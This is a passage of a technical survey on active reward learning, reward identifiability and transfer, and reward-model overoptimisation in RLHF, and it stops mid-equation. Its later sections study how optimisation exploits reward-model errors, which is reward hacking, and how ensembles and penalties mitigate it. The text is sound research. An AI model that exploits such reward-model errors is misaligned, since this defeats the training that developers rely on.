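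This example only works if the learner distinguishes very similar probabilities. In the first state, the expert takes the better action either 99.97% or 99.9994% of the time. Bajgar and colleagues sorted probabilities into ten bins in their experiments, as Lopes and colleagues had proposed. If the bins are equally wide, both values fall in the top one and the entropy is zero. But the problem returns if the better action is worth 1.5 or 2, because the two probabilities are then 73% and 88%, which fall in different bins.

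Kweon, Hwang and Park (2023) extended the idea to whole trajectories by summing the entropy of the expert's next action over every state visited. Unlike information gain, this sum doesn't subtract the expert's randomness, so a state where the expert chooses at random looks highly informative. One of Bajgar and colleagues' gridworlds has a "jail" cell that an agent can never leave, so all five actions there are equally good. The expert's next action in the jail has the maximum entropy, $\ln 5=1.61$ nats, but the information gain is zero. A learner using the entropy rule asked for a demonstration from the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Reward-EIG, the information gain about the reward, led to an optimal policy within 10 demonstrations in all 16 runs.

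### Asking where the policy might lose most

Another rule for choosing questions uses the value-at-risk bound on regret. In *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Brown, Cui and Niekum (2019) introduce ActiveVaR, which calculates the 0.95 value-at-risk of the apprentice policy's regret separately for each possible starting state. The learner asks for the correct action in the state with the highest value-at-risk, and stops when even that is below a threshold.

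In random 8 by 8 gridworlds with 48 features, ActiveVaR reduced regret faster than policy entropy did. A smaller example shows why. Every route from the rightmost cells crosses blue terrain, so knowing how bad blue is wouldn't change the route from there. The policy-entropy learner still asked a second question next to a blue cell, while the ActiveVaR learner moved on to a yellow one. ActiveVaR's advantage over random questions was small where most cells were informative, but in a world with few informative cells, random questioning needed 3.45 times as many demonstrations as ActiveVaR to bring the worst-case regret below 0.01.

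Brown and colleagues also compared the regret-based ActiveVaR with ARC, an earlier method by Cui and Niekum that maximises information gain about the reward. In this test, the robot showed a trajectory and a simulated person marked its good and bad parts. ARC reduced regret more per question, but it took 866 seconds to choose each question, while ActiveVaR took 0.01 seconds. This reverses the usual argument that regret-based methods ask better questions but need more computation.

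A two-state example from Bajgar and colleagues shows how ActiveVaR can choose badly. In state $s_0$, one action gives a reward of 2 and the other gives −2, and both lead to $s_1$. There, one action gives 10 and the other −10, and the episode ends. The learner knows the possible rewards in each state but not which action gives which. A wrong choice therefore loses 4 in $s_0$ and 20 in $s_1$.

Starting from $s_1$, the regret is 0 or 20 with equal probability. Starting from $s_0$, it is 0, 4, $20\gamma$ or $4+20\gamma$, each with probability one quarter. The 0.9 value-at-risk is thus 20 for $s_1$ and $4+20\gamma$ for $s_0$, so the learner asks in $s_0$ whenever $\gamma$ is above 0.8. (The paper prints 10 and $2+10\gamma$, which are the average regrets, but they give the same threshold.)

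To see what each question is worth, suppose that the expert's answer reliably reveals the best action and that each state is equally likely to be the start. The expected regret before any question is

$$\tfrac12(2+10\gamma)+\tfrac12(10)=6+5\gamma.$$

Before any question, the expected regret is $6+5\gamma$. The paper prints $6+10\gamma$, which omits the factor of one half on the second state's share of the loss. Asking in $s_0$ lowers the expected regret to $5+5\gamma$, and asking in $s_1$ lowers it to 1. With $\gamma=0.9$, it falls from 10.5 to 9.5 after a question in $s_0$, or to 1 after a question in $s_1$. Under the printed formula, the question in $s_0$ would appear to lower the expected regret by 5.5 instead of 1.

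Value-at-risk identifies states from which the learner might lose, but most of the loss from $s_0$ comes from a later choice. Bajgar and colleagues suggest using the immediate regret instead, which is the loss from one action if the agent acts optimally afterwards. That loss can be 4 in $s_0$ and 20 in $s_1$, so the learner would ask about $s_1$, where it makes the later choice. They still consider ActiveVaR a strong method because it did well in their experiments.

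### Asking about the difference between good policies

Another approach is to compare policies that might be optimal. Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020), in *Active Preference Learning Using Maximum Regret*, had a person choose between the best trajectories for two candidate rewards. Ellis and colleagues give the rule. Let $\xi_i$ be the best trajectory for candidate $R_i$. The learner picks the pair of candidates with the largest

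$$p_1p_2\big[R_1(\xi_1)-R_1(\xi_2)+R_2(\xi_2)-R_2(\xi_1)\big].$$

The bracket is the regret from planning with $R_2$ when $R_1$ is true, plus the regret from the opposite mistake. In the mud grid, it is 6 for mud costs of 0 and 6, and 3 for costs of 0 and 3. It is zero for costs of 3 and 6 because the detour is best for both, so the learner never picks a pair of trajectories just to distinguish 3 from 6. Ellis and colleagues report that this rule was better at finding optimal trajectories than choosing questions by information gain about the reward. However, it requires finding the best trajectory for every candidate reward, and it only works for questions that compare those trajectories.

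Lindner, Turchetta and colleagues (2021), in *Information Directed Reward Learning for Reinforcement Learning*, allow other types of question. Their method draws rewards from the posterior and finds a good policy for each, which gives a set of candidate policies. It then selects the two candidates whose difference in return is most uncertain, and asks the question with the highest information gain about that difference:

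$$q^*=\arg\max_q I\big(G(\pi_1)-G(\pi_2);\,y\mid q,D\big)$$

Here $G(\pi)$ is the expected return of policy $\pi$ under the unknown reward. Information gain about which policy is optimal was considered, but it would assign value to distinguishing two policies with almost the same return.

In their example, a robot collects food for someone whose tastes it doesn't know. Only two routes are plausible in the time it has. Both collect a cherry and neither reaches a pear, but one collects an apple and the other collects corn. If the person's ratings of the four foods are independent and each has a variance of 1, the difference in return between the routes has a variance of 2. Asking about the apple lowers this to 1, and asking about the corn as well lowers it to zero. Asking about the cherry or the pear doesn't change it, though each rating gives the same amount of information about the reward.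 The robot therefore needs two questions to identify the better route, instead of the four it would need to learn the whole reward.

The largest improvement came in two simulated corridors, where a robot had to walk to a goal and stop there. A simulated expert rated short clips of movement. This table shows the regret of the policy after 20 ratings:

| How the learner chose clips | Swimming robot | Four-legged robot |
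|---|---|---|
| At random | 11.8 | 15 |
| Information about the reward | 13.3 | 17.2 |
| Information about return differences, with 20 updates of the candidate policies | 2.4 | 2.2 |
| The same, with one update | 7.6 | 12 |

The return-difference method produced much better policies, although the reward it learned was not necessarily more accurate overall. Choosing questions by information gain about the reward did no better than choosing them at random. The corridor suits the return-difference method because the available clips covered the whole corridor and many were irrelevant to the robot's current policy. With full updates, the method also took Lindner and colleagues about 40 hours of computation, compared with two or three for the simpler methods.

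Lindner and colleagues' method beat the alternatives, including maximum regret, in a driving simulator where the questions compared whole trajectories, but its lead over information gain about the reward was small. In a set of standard robot-movement tasks with 1,400 comparisons, it learned faster on average but did worse than random questioning in a few tasks. Each task had only five runs, and Lindner and colleagues suspect that much of the variation came from which clips were available to ask about. A regret-based rule can only choose among the questions available, so it can't make up for a poor set of candidates.

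### Making the remaining rewards agree

Ellis and colleagues aim at the average distance between two draws from the posterior. The designer first picks a distance $d$ that ignores differences that don't matter for the task. The learner then asks the question $Q$ that should leave the lowest average distance, which is

$$\sum_q\frac{\mathbb{E}_{R,R'}\big[P(q\mid Q,R)\,P(q\mid Q,R')\,d(R,R')\big]}{P(q\mid Q)}.$$

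The sum runs over the possible answers $q$. For each answer, a pair of rewards counts in proportion to the probability that both would lead to that answer. A good question therefore distinguishes rewards that are far apart, but need not distinguish rewards that are close together. The learner can calculate the whole expression from samples of its current posterior, without sampling again for each possible answer.

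Ellis and colleagues tried three distances between rewards. The first was EPIC, which ignores differences in shaping and scale. The second compared the answers that two rewards predict to a set of questions, and the third compared the strength of the preferences they imply between trajectories. In each experiment, the learner inferred a reward from questions about one domain and used it in another. The experiments used artificial trajectories, two models of robot arm that feed a patient, and Reddit comments. In the Reddit experiment, the learner asked about a veterinary forum and then judged writing in a philosophy forum. The question-selection rules based on these distances outperformed information gain about the reward by up to 85%.

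However, they measured success by how closely the learned reward matched the true one under the same three distances. They didn't train policies and measure their return, so their results don't show whether the learner reached a good policy sooner. Their rules also used examples from the second domain to choose questions, while the information-gain rule did not. Some of the improvement may come from these examples rather than from leaving out irrelevant differences.

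### Whether each action is good enough

PAC-EIG, by Bajgar and colleagues, has the strongest guarantee. PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", which here means that the apprentice policy's regret is below $\varepsilon$ with posterior probability at least $1-\delta$. This is the same kind of condition as a limit on value-at-risk.

Maximising information gain about the policy's total regret can fail even in a single state. Suppose one action is worth 0 and two others are worth 50 and −100, but the learner doesn't know which of those two is which. It takes the action worth 0, since the others are worth −25 on average. Its regret is certain to be 50, so a demonstration would provide no information about the amount of regret, even though it could show the learner how to avoid it.

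PAC-EIG therefore compares the apprentice's action in each state with every alternative separately. It puts each comparison in one of three categories:

- The apprentice's action is correct if the alternative is no better.
- It is approximately correct if the alternative is better by less than $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$.
- It is not correct if the alternative is better by at least that much.

The learner queries the demonstration with the highest information gain about all these categories together. In the example with the safe action, it is uncertain which alternative is better, so a demonstration is informative.

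If $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)=1$ in the mud grid, the detour is correct when the mud's penalty is 3 or 6, but not when the mud is harmless. After one demonstration, a second would provide 0.16 nats of information about the reward. Of these, 0.10 nats are about whether the detour is correct, and the rest only help distinguish a penalty of 3 from a penalty of 6. Reward-EIG counts all 0.16 nats, while PAC-EIG counts only the 0.10 nats about the detour.

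The proof that PAC-EIG eventually succeeds starts from the case where no policy meets the PAC condition. There must then be a state where the apprentice's action has a probability of at least $\delta/|S|$ of being incorrect, because the total regret can't exceed the largest immediate regret divided by $1-\gamma$. A demonstration in that state is informative. While it is learning, the apprentice takes the action most likely to be optimal, so that action is optimal with probability at least $1/|A|$. If it is optimal, a Boltzmann-rational expert takes it at least as often as any alternative. If an alternative is better by $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)$, the expert takes the alternative at least $e^{\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}$ times as often. Watching the expert therefore provides some minimum amount of information about which case holds.

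Third, the learner starts with a finite amount of uncertainty about the categories. Dividing the largest possible starting entropy by the minimum gain gives a limit on the expected number of demonstrations:

$$\frac{4\ln 3\;|S|^2|A|^3(|A|-1)^4}{\delta\,\big(1-e^{-\beta(1-\gamma)\varepsilon}\big)^2}$$

The limit is extremely loose. For a gridworld with 100 cells, 5 actions, $\beta=4$, $\gamma=0.9$ and $\varepsilon=\delta=0.1$, it is about 9 trillion demonstrations. In practice, about 50 were enough for a version of the rule in such a gridworld. The proof is still useful because it shows that the learner can't get stuck in an uninformative state the way it did in the jail.

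### Two start states or sixty-four

Bajgar and colleagues tested their rules in two kinds of gridworld where every cell had its own random reward. They ran each test with 16 random seeds. The expert answered each question with one action in one state.

The first kind had 100 cells but only two possible starting cells. This test also included a version of PAC-EIG that multiplies the immediate regret in each state by the discounted number of visits the apprentice is expected to make there. By step 50, this weighted version had reached zero true regret and met the PAC condition. Reward-EIG and ActiveVaR were clearly behind it on regret, and the unweighted PAC-EIG did only about as well as those two. The weighted version's advantage therefore came from concentrating on states the apprentice would visit, since targeting regret alone did not improve on Reward-EIG.

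The second kind had 64 cells, and the agent could start in any of them. Here Reward-EIG and the regret-based rules did about equally well on both regret and entropy, and ActiveVaR roughly matched them. Questions that gave the learner information about the reward also improved its policy. The two kinds of gridworld differed in size and in $\beta$ as well as in their starting cells, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of the starting cells. Comparing the weighted and unweighted rules gives better evidence, since both were tested on the same gridworlds.

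Mehta, Paria and colleagues (2021), in *An Experimental Design Perspective on Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, also focus on states that the agent will visit. Their learner knows the reward but has to discover the transition probabilities, which may require a computationally demanding simulation. They choose each experiment to learn about the optimal policy's trajectory rather than the full policy, because the full policy also covers states that the agent never reaches. Their learner needed 5 to 1,000 times less data than other methods that learn a model of the environment.

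These experiments suggest that decision-aimed questions help most when much of the reward doesn't affect the agent's route, as in the corridors and the gridworld with two starting cells. They help little when most of the reward matters, as in the driving simulator and the gridworld with 64 starting cells. Their advantage is probably also larger when rewards vary independently from cell to cell, because a question about a distant cell then reveals nothing about the cells on the route. If cells share a few types of terrain, the answer applies along the route too. In the gridworld with the jail, which had three types of obstacle with unknown rewards, Reward-EIG and the regret-based rule both found the optimal policy within 10 demonstrations.

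### Good stopping tests and bad questions

Even with unlimited computation, always asking the question with the highest value of information could be a poor strategy. Golovin, Krause and Ray (2010), in *Near-Optimal Bayesian Active Learning with Noisy Observations*, study this strategy in a problem they call equivalence class determination. The learner groups together hypotheses that lead to the same decision, and asks questions until all the remaining hypotheses are in one group, so it doesn't need to know which of them is true.

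One example supports decision-aimed questions. Suppose there are 1,000 equally likely rewards, and the first 999 recommend the same policy. Each question reveals whether one particular reward is the true one. All the questions are equally informative about the reward, but only the question about the last one matters for choosing a policy. A learner that chooses questions by information gain about the reward and breaks ties badly needs about 500 questions on average, although the question about the last reward would be enough.

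Another example has the opposite result. In a restated version, a robot must put a parcel on the correct one of 1,024 shelves. It can ask the owner about each of the ten binary digits of the shelf's number, but it doesn't know which of the owner's two words means yes. It could find out by asking an eleventh question. It can also point at one shelf and watch for a nod, which it understands.

Any one of the eleven questions, asked on its own, leaves all the shelves equally likely, so its value of information and its information gain about the correct shelf are both zero. Pointing at a shelf raises the robot's chance of choosing correctly from 1 in 1,024 to 2 in 1,024. A robot that always asks the most valuable single question will therefore point at one shelf after another, which takes about 512 questions on average. A robot that chooses questions by how much they reveal about everything it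 doesn't know, including what the words mean, needs only 11, because each of the eleven questions provides 1 bit and pointing at a shelf provides only 0.01 bits.

The rule by Ellis and colleagues can fail in the same way. If the distance between two hypotheses is 0 when they specify the same shelf and 1 otherwise, asking any one of the eleven questions leaves the average distance at 0.999.

The mud grid has a milder version of the problem. After one demonstration, a second has no value on its own, because the detour stays best whichever way the owner moves. If the owner enters the mud, the mud's mean cost falls from 4.3 to 1.9, which is still above 1.71. But two more demonstrations together have a value of 0.07, because the learner would change its plan if the owner entered the mud both times. A learner that stops when no single question has value would therefore stop too early.

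A stopping test and a rule for choosing questions therefore need different properties. The EVPI is a good stopping test because no set of future questions can be worth more than perfect information. If the EVPI is less than the cost of asking, the learner can safely stop. But the EVPI doesn't show which question to ask first, and how much a question immediately lowers it is a poor guide when questions are useful only in combination.

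Golovin and colleagues propose a rule that gives credit for such questions. They draw a line between every two hypotheses with different best decisions, and weight it by the product of the hypotheses' probabilities. An answer cuts a line if it rules out at least one of the two hypotheses, and the learner asks the question expected to cut the most weight. In the shelf example, finding out which word means yes rules out half the hypotheses and cuts three quarters of the weight, so this robot also needs only 11 questions. In general, the expected number of questions is at most $2\ln(1/p_{\min})+1$ times the lowest possible, where $p_{\min}$ is the smallest prior probability of any hypothesis.

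They tested a faster approximation of this rule by using it to find out which of four economic theories best describes how a person chooses between lotteries. With 1,000 simulated people whose answers were noisy, choosing questions by value of information did significantly worse than choosing at random. Information gain did better than random choice, and the approximation did better still. When the parameters of the theories were also uncertain, information gain did slightly better than the approximation.

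PAC-EIG and the return-difference method avoid part of this problem because they maximise information about regret or return instead of immediate improvement. In the mud grid, the second demonstration has no immediate value but gives 0.10 nats of information about whether the detour is correct, so a PAC-EIG learner would still ask for it. Both methods would still undervalue learning the owner's words, because that answer alone gives no information about which shelf is best.

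## Does agreement on a policy survive a new environment or harder optimisation?

A regret bound applies to a particular policy in a particular environment. In the mud grid, the learner could settle on the detour without knowing how large the penalty for mud was, until building work lengthened the detour. The second factual question dividing the four positions is whether rewards that agree on a policy still agree when the environment changes, or when a stronger optimiser searches for behaviour that scores well. If they do, a learner can safely stop once its regret is low; otherwise, it may need to keep narrowing the reward itself.

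### Which ambiguities are harmless

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, describe a source of data as a function $f$ of the true reward $R^*$. For example, $f$ might give the expert's policy. With unlimited data, the learner arrives at some reward $R'$ for which $f(R')=f(R^*)$. Whatever the learner wants to calculate from the reward, such as an optimal policy, is another function $g$. The remaining ambiguity is harmless for that use if

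$$f(R')=f(R^*)\ \Rightarrow\ g(R')=g(R^*).$$

Several kinds of data leave the reward partly unknown. STARC distances ignore one of the resulting ambiguities, redistribution, which is the rearrangement of reward among an action's next states.

| Unlimited data of this kind | What stays unknown | Enough for an optimal policy in the same environment? |
|---|---|---|
| A Boltzmann-rational policy | Potential shaping and redistribution | Yes |
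| Noisy comparisons of trajectory fragments | Rewards for impossible transitions | Yes |
| Noisy comparisons of whole trajectories | Some potential shaping, and rewards for unreachable transitions | Yes |
| Noiseless comparisons of fragments | In some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which are zero | Not always |

Noise in a person's answers helps because the frequency of their mistakes shows how much better one option is than another. Noiseless answers may show only that $x > 1 > 0$. That order doesn't determine whether to choose a guaranteed 1 or an even chance of $x$ or 0, because the gamble is better only if $x$ is above 2.

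Most data sources are therefore good enough for finding an optimal policy, provided that the environment stays the same and the learner has the right model of the person. In that setting, the learner does not need to identify the reward.

### A ferry with a new timetable

Redistribution is no longer harmless when transition probabilities change. Suppose a robot can send a parcel by road, which always earns 1, or by ferry. The ferry docks at a north pier or a south pier with equal probability, and the customer lives near one of them. Under reward $R_N$, the ferry earns 4 if it docks in the north and 0 if it docks in the south. Under $R_S$, these values are swapped. The ferry earns 2 on average under both rewards, so it is the better choice.

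The Boltzmann likelihood depends only on these averages, so no number of demonstrations can distinguish $R_N$ from $R_S$. If the learner gives each a probability of one half, the posterior's entropy is 0.69 nats. Before the timetable changes, the ferry's expected regret and value-at-risk are both zero, as is the STARC distance between the two rewards when calculated for this environment.

| Dockings in the north | Ferry under $R_N$ | Ferry under $R_S$ | Road |
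|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 75% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 0.4 | 1 |

At 90%, the ferry is best under $R_N$ and the road is best under $R_S$. The ferry is still the learner's best choice on average, but its expected regret is now 0.3 and its 0.95 value-at-risk is 0.6. The learner could have prevented most of this regret by asking the customer to compare a ferry trip ending in the north with one ending in the south. With $\beta=1$, the customer would answer correctly 98% of the time, and the expected regret under the new timetable would fall to about 0.03. Under the old timetable, the answer couldn't have changed the robot's choice, so a learner that considered only its regret there would have had no reason to ask.

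Skalse and colleagues prove a more general result. If an action's transition probabilities change, redistributing reward under the old probabilities can give that action any expected reward under the new ones. For instance, rewards of 124.5 for the north pier and −120.5 for the south still average 2 under the old timetable, but give the ferry an expected reward of 100 under the new one. If the probability of reaching the north pier rose only from 50% to 51%, rewards of 4,902 and −4,898 would have the same effect.

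Bounding the rewards also limits the damage in these examples. If the ferry's rewards must lie between 0 and 4, the ferry remains at least as good as the road until more than 75% of dockings are in the north. But as with a wrong discount factor, this protection comes only from the prior.

The theorem also requires rewards that depend on the next state. A learner could avoid redistribution by giving each action a single reward, but it would then value the ferry at 2 under every timetable. Its posterior would be narrower but wrong about the new timetable, whichever pier the customer lives near.

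Rewards that depend only on the state and action have a different ambiguity. In Cao and colleagues' identification theorem, the shaping terms are averages over the next state under the old transition probabilities, so unlike ordinary potential shaping, they may not cancel when those probabilities change.

### How reward errors become losses elsewhere

Even without this ambiguity, the learner has to estimate the reward from limited data. In *Provably Efficient Learning of Transferable Rewards*, Metelli, Ramponi and colleagues (2021) consider a learner that observes an expert in a source environment and uses the inferred reward in a target environment. They assume that every reward that explains the expert's behaviour in the source would also explain it in the target. The ferry example violates this assumption, because $R_N$ and $R_S$ agree under the old timetable but disagree under the new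 one. Metelli and colleagues consider the assumption unavoidable in their setting, since seeing an expert take an action doesn't show how much worse the other actions are.

With ambiguity ruled out, the loss in the target depends on where the errors are. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the discounted number of times that policy $\pi$ is expected to take action $a$ in state $s$ in the target environment. If $\pi^*$ is optimal for the true reward $R$ and $\hat\pi$ is optimal for the estimate $\hat R$, the three-part split that gave the direct bound on regret now gives

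$$\text{regret}(\hat\pi,R)\le\sum_{s,a}\big(d^{\pi^*}(s,a)+d^{\hat\pi}(s,a)\big)\,|R(s,a)-\hat R(s,a)|.$$

An error matters only if one of these two policies encounters it in the target. Metelli and colleagues prove a similar bound on errors in the optimal $Q$-values, then multiply that bound by $2/(1-\gamma')$ to bound the regret, where $\gamma'$ is the target's discount factor. Their algorithm, TRAVEL, collects data where good policies for the target would go. In a small chain of states, TRAVEL came close to optimal performance with less than half the samples that uniform sampling needed.

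They also compared it with behavioural cloning, which copies the expert's actions without inferring a reward. In a 3 by 3 grid, an obstacle in the central cell blocked the agent 80% of the time in the source environment and between 0% and 80% of the time in the target environments. Cloning did worse the more the target differed from the source, while the inferred reward led to an optimal policy. All their experiments used rewards that depend only on the state, which makes the reward much less ambiguous.

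Metelli, Lazzati and Restelli (2023), in *Towards Theoretical Understanding of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks with a fixed number of steps, $H$. They prove that if a learner recovers, to within $\varepsilon$, the whole set of rewards that explain the expert, the loss from using the recovered rewards is at most proportional to $H\varepsilon$. The guarantee covers only the environment where the expert acted. When the transition probabilities can differ at each step, the number of samples needed for this accuracy grows at least as fast as $H^3/\varepsilon^2$.

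A version of one of their examples shows how a small loss in the original environment can become a large one in another. The true reward is 1 in a good state and −1 in a bad state. The expert chooses an action that leads to the good state 51% of the time over one that leads there 50% of the time. A learner that mistakes the 51% for 49% concludes that the bad state is at least as good as the good one. Ranking the two states in the wrong order loses 0.02 in the original environment. If a new environment lets the agent go straight to either state, the same mistake loses 2.

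### Environments that are too alike

Watching the same agent in two environments can reveal more of the reward, but only if the environments differ enough, as *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) shows. Its example has two states, 0 and 1, and the agent gets a reward of 1 for each step in state 1. In the first environment, the next state is 0 with probability 75% whatever the agent does. In the second, the next state is 0 with probability 25%, except that one action in state 0 raises this probability by a small amount $b$.

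For any $b$ above zero, the pair passes Rolland and colleagues' matrix test, so exact knowledge of both experts' policies would identify the reward up to a constant. But the exact opposite of the true reward explains the first expert's behaviour perfectly and the second's almost perfectly. In a third environment, where the agent has more control over the next state, acting on the opposite reward loses about 4.81 in total discounted reward, which can't exceed 10 there.

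The entropy of a reward posterior would give some warning of this danger, which regret in the training environments does not reveal. If $b=0.01$, the second expert takes the unusual action in state 0 about 49.8% of the time under the true reward and 50.2% under its opposite. Each choice provides only about 0.00004 nats of evidence on average, so the learner would need to see about 74,000 choices to reach odds of 20 to 1. If the two rewards started with equal probability, the entropy would hardly fall, while acting on the wrong reward loses almost nothing in the first two environments.

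Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour replace the yes-or-no matrix test with principal angles, which measure how close the two environments' unidentifiable directions are to each other. If the angles are large enough, demonstrations from two experts can produce a reward that transfers to any transition probabilities. The paper also gives conditions under which one expert is enough when the transition probabilities change only slightly.

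In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the learner chooses which environment the expert demonstrates in. It first cycles through the available environments, then picks whichever would provide the most information about parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations left uncertain. The bound on regret in each available environment is proportional to the information still to be gained there, so learning about the reward also lowers the worst regret over the whole set. For environments outside the set, the bound has an extra term that more demonstrations can't reduce, because it comes from parts of the reward that matter there but have no effect in any available environment.

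The experiments include 1,000 unseen environments with 20 states and five actions. This table shows the worst regret, multiplied by 100, after 100 demonstrations. The training environments differed from each other either by about the same amount or by uneven amounts.

| Method | Equally different | Unevenly different |
|---|---|---|
| Infer a reward, choosing environments by information gain | 2.86 | 12.63 |
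| Infer a reward, taking environments in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Infer a reward in one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
| Copy the expert's actions in one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |

A reward inferred in one environment did worse than copying the expert's actions, the reverse of the result in the 3 by 3 grid. This is probably because every state-action pair could have its own reward here, which left more ambiguity. A reward is therefore not always easier to transfer than a policy. Watching the expert in several environments helped in both sets. Choosing the environments by information gain added little when they were equally different, but when they were unevenly different, it reduced the loss by more than taking them in turn had.

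The choice of environment also mattered in a set of 100 random mazes. A learner that chose mazes by information gain did as well with 20 demonstrations as one that took the mazes in turn did with 100. It often chose mazes where walls blocked every goal. If such a maze is otherwise open, the expert wanders at random, which shows that all the cells it can reach are equally good.

### When optimisation finds the errors

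An optimiser can lead an agent into unfamiliar situations even if the environment stays the same. This matters for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way of training chatbots. Developers fit a reward model to people's choices between pairs of replies, then train the language model to produce replies that score highly.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024), in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*, study what they call error-regret mismatch, in which a reward model has a low average error on its data distribution but optimising it produces a policy with high regret. They prove that, if the data give every state-action pair some probability, a low enough average error does guarantee low regret. The direct bound shows why. If the rarest pair has probability $d_{\min}$, an average error of $\varepsilon$ allows an error of at most $\varepsilon/d_{\min}$ on any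 pair, so

$$\text{regret}\le\frac{2\varepsilon}{d_{\min}(1-\gamma)}.$$

The error has to be very low. With a million possible replies to one prompt, $d_{\min}$ is at most one in a million. Keeping this bound at 0.1 then requires an average error of no more than 0.00000005. Fluri and colleagues also prove that, for any fixed average error above zero, some realistic data distributions allow a mismatch.

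Suppose one in 1,000 of a language model's replies is of an odd kind that is worse than all the others. A reward model ranks these odd replies above everything else but ranks the rest correctly, so it orders 99.8% of random pairs correctly. One simple way to use the reward model is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ replies and keeps the one with the highest score.

| Replies generated | Probability of choosing an odd reply |
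|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |

If a posterior is evenly split between this reward model and a correct one, the two models choose the same reply 99% of the time with $n=10$, but only 37% with $n=1{,}000$. The posterior is the same in both cases, so how often the models agree on a reply depends on how hard the learner optimises.

### What a penalty on the policy changes

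RLHF usually restrains the optimiser with a penalty for moving away from the original language model. Let $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)$ be the original probability of reply $y$ to some prompt, and let $\lambda$ set the strength of a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence from $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy, as *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (2026) restates the standard result, is

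$$\pi(y)\propto\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\exp\big(\hat R(y)/\lambda\big).$$

Fluri and colleagues prove that error-regret mismatch can persist under such penalties. Suppose that ordinary replies are worth 1, the odd reply is worth 0 and has a probability of one in a thousand under the original model, and $\lambda=0.1$. If the reward model scores the odd reply at 1.69 and gets the rest right, the trained model will produce the odd reply half the time, even though the average error on the original model's replies is only 0.0017. If the odd reply's original probability were one in a million, a score of 2.38 would have the same effect, with an average error of only 0.0000024. As the reply becomes rarer, the required score grows only logarithmically, while the average error falls almost in proportion to the reply's probability.

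The penalty does protect against errors of limited size. If the reward model never scores the one-in-1,000 reply more than 0.3 above the ordinary ones, the trained model produces it at most 2% of the time. A larger $\lambda$ protects against larger errors but also limits improvement. Suppose the original model gives a good reply 10% of the time, and that reply is really worth 1 more than the others. With $\lambda=0.1$, its probability rises to more than 99.9%, but with $\lambda=1$ it reaches only 23%.

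Under a penalty, scaling the reward by a positive constant can also change the optimal policy, because doubling the reward has the same effect as halving $\lambda$. Skalse and colleagues give another reason why agreement on the optimal policy may not be enough, which is that practical algorithms may not find that policy. They suggest that it may be wise to preserve the ranking of all policies.

### Ensembles that agree on test data

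Researchers working on language models often replace the posterior with an ensemble, a set of reward models trained on the same comparisons from different random starting points. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found in *Helping or Herding?* that reward models that performed similarly on ordinary test data could give very different scores once they were used to improve a language model. Training a language model against one reward model didn't necessarily raise its score from another trained on the same data.

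In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) used a larger reward model in place of human judges. They scored replies by the lowest score in an ensemble of reward models, or by the average score minus a penalty for disagreement. With best-of-$n$ sampling, this almost eliminated the decline in true quality from optimising too hard, and improved performance by up to 70%. With reinforcement learning, it reduced the decline, and adding a small divergence penalty prevented it.

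Eisenstein and colleagues also found that ensembles helped, especially when the members were pretrained separately. But language models could still exploit errors that every member shared. Both studies measure ensemble disagreement, which reflects how much the result of training varies with the random starting point. This is different from the width of a true posterior, because the members aren't weighted by a prior and a likelihood. Disagreement about an optimised reply is therefore a good reason for caution, but agreement is only weak evidence that the score is right.

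Accuracy on held-out comparisons is a poor substitute too. Wen, Lou and colleagues (*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, 2024) found only a weak positive correlation, in a synthetic setting, between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the policy trained on it. Reward models with similar accuracy could produce policies of quite different quality. How well accuracy predicted policy quality also depended on how they measured accuracy.

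Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that training can be very slow even with a perfectly accurate reward model, if the reward model gives similar scores to the replies that the language model tends to produce. For example, if a language model starts with two equally likely replies and the better one scores 0.01 higher, the initial gradient is 100 times weaker than if it scored 1 higher. With $\lambda=0.1$, the better reply's final probability is also only 52.5%, compared with more than 99.9% for the larger gap. Both reward models rank every pair correctly and have the same optimal policy. The variation in scores also depends on the language model, so a reward model that works well for training one language model may work badly for another.

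### Newer ways to represent the uncertainty

Several papers from 2026 try to improve reward models' uncertainty estimates. The survey *From Passive Metric to Active Signal* (2026) describes Bayesian reward models, which learn a posterior over the network's weights instead of a single set of weights. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026) approximate a posterior over hidden factors in the reward. They push most factors towards zero so that the model relies less on misleading features such as a reply's length, and they report less over-optimisation and better results when the data change. An approximate posterior of this kind is closer to a reward posterior than an ensemble is, but its width depends on the approximation as well as the data.

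Other methods reduce the influence of uncertain rewards. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) calibrates reward intervals using conformal prediction, which sets their width from errors on held-out data. It then gives unreliable scores less weight in training. In tests on three preference datasets, this method led to less reward hacking than a standard training method. But conformal guarantees normally require new cases to resemble the held-out ones, and optimised replies may not resemble them. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reports 93.6% fewer incidents of reward hacking, but this result comes from gridworlds and is weak evidence about language models.

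The way a learner uses its uncertainty can matter as much as how well it measures it. *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* examines a standard derivation that treats $e^{r/\lambda}$ as the probability that a reply is optimal, with rewards shifted so that the highest possible reward is zero. Averaging this probability over the uncertainty in $r$ gives an effective reward of

$$\tilde r=\lambda\ln\mathbb{E}\big[e^{r/\lambda}\big]\ge\mathbb{E}[r],$$

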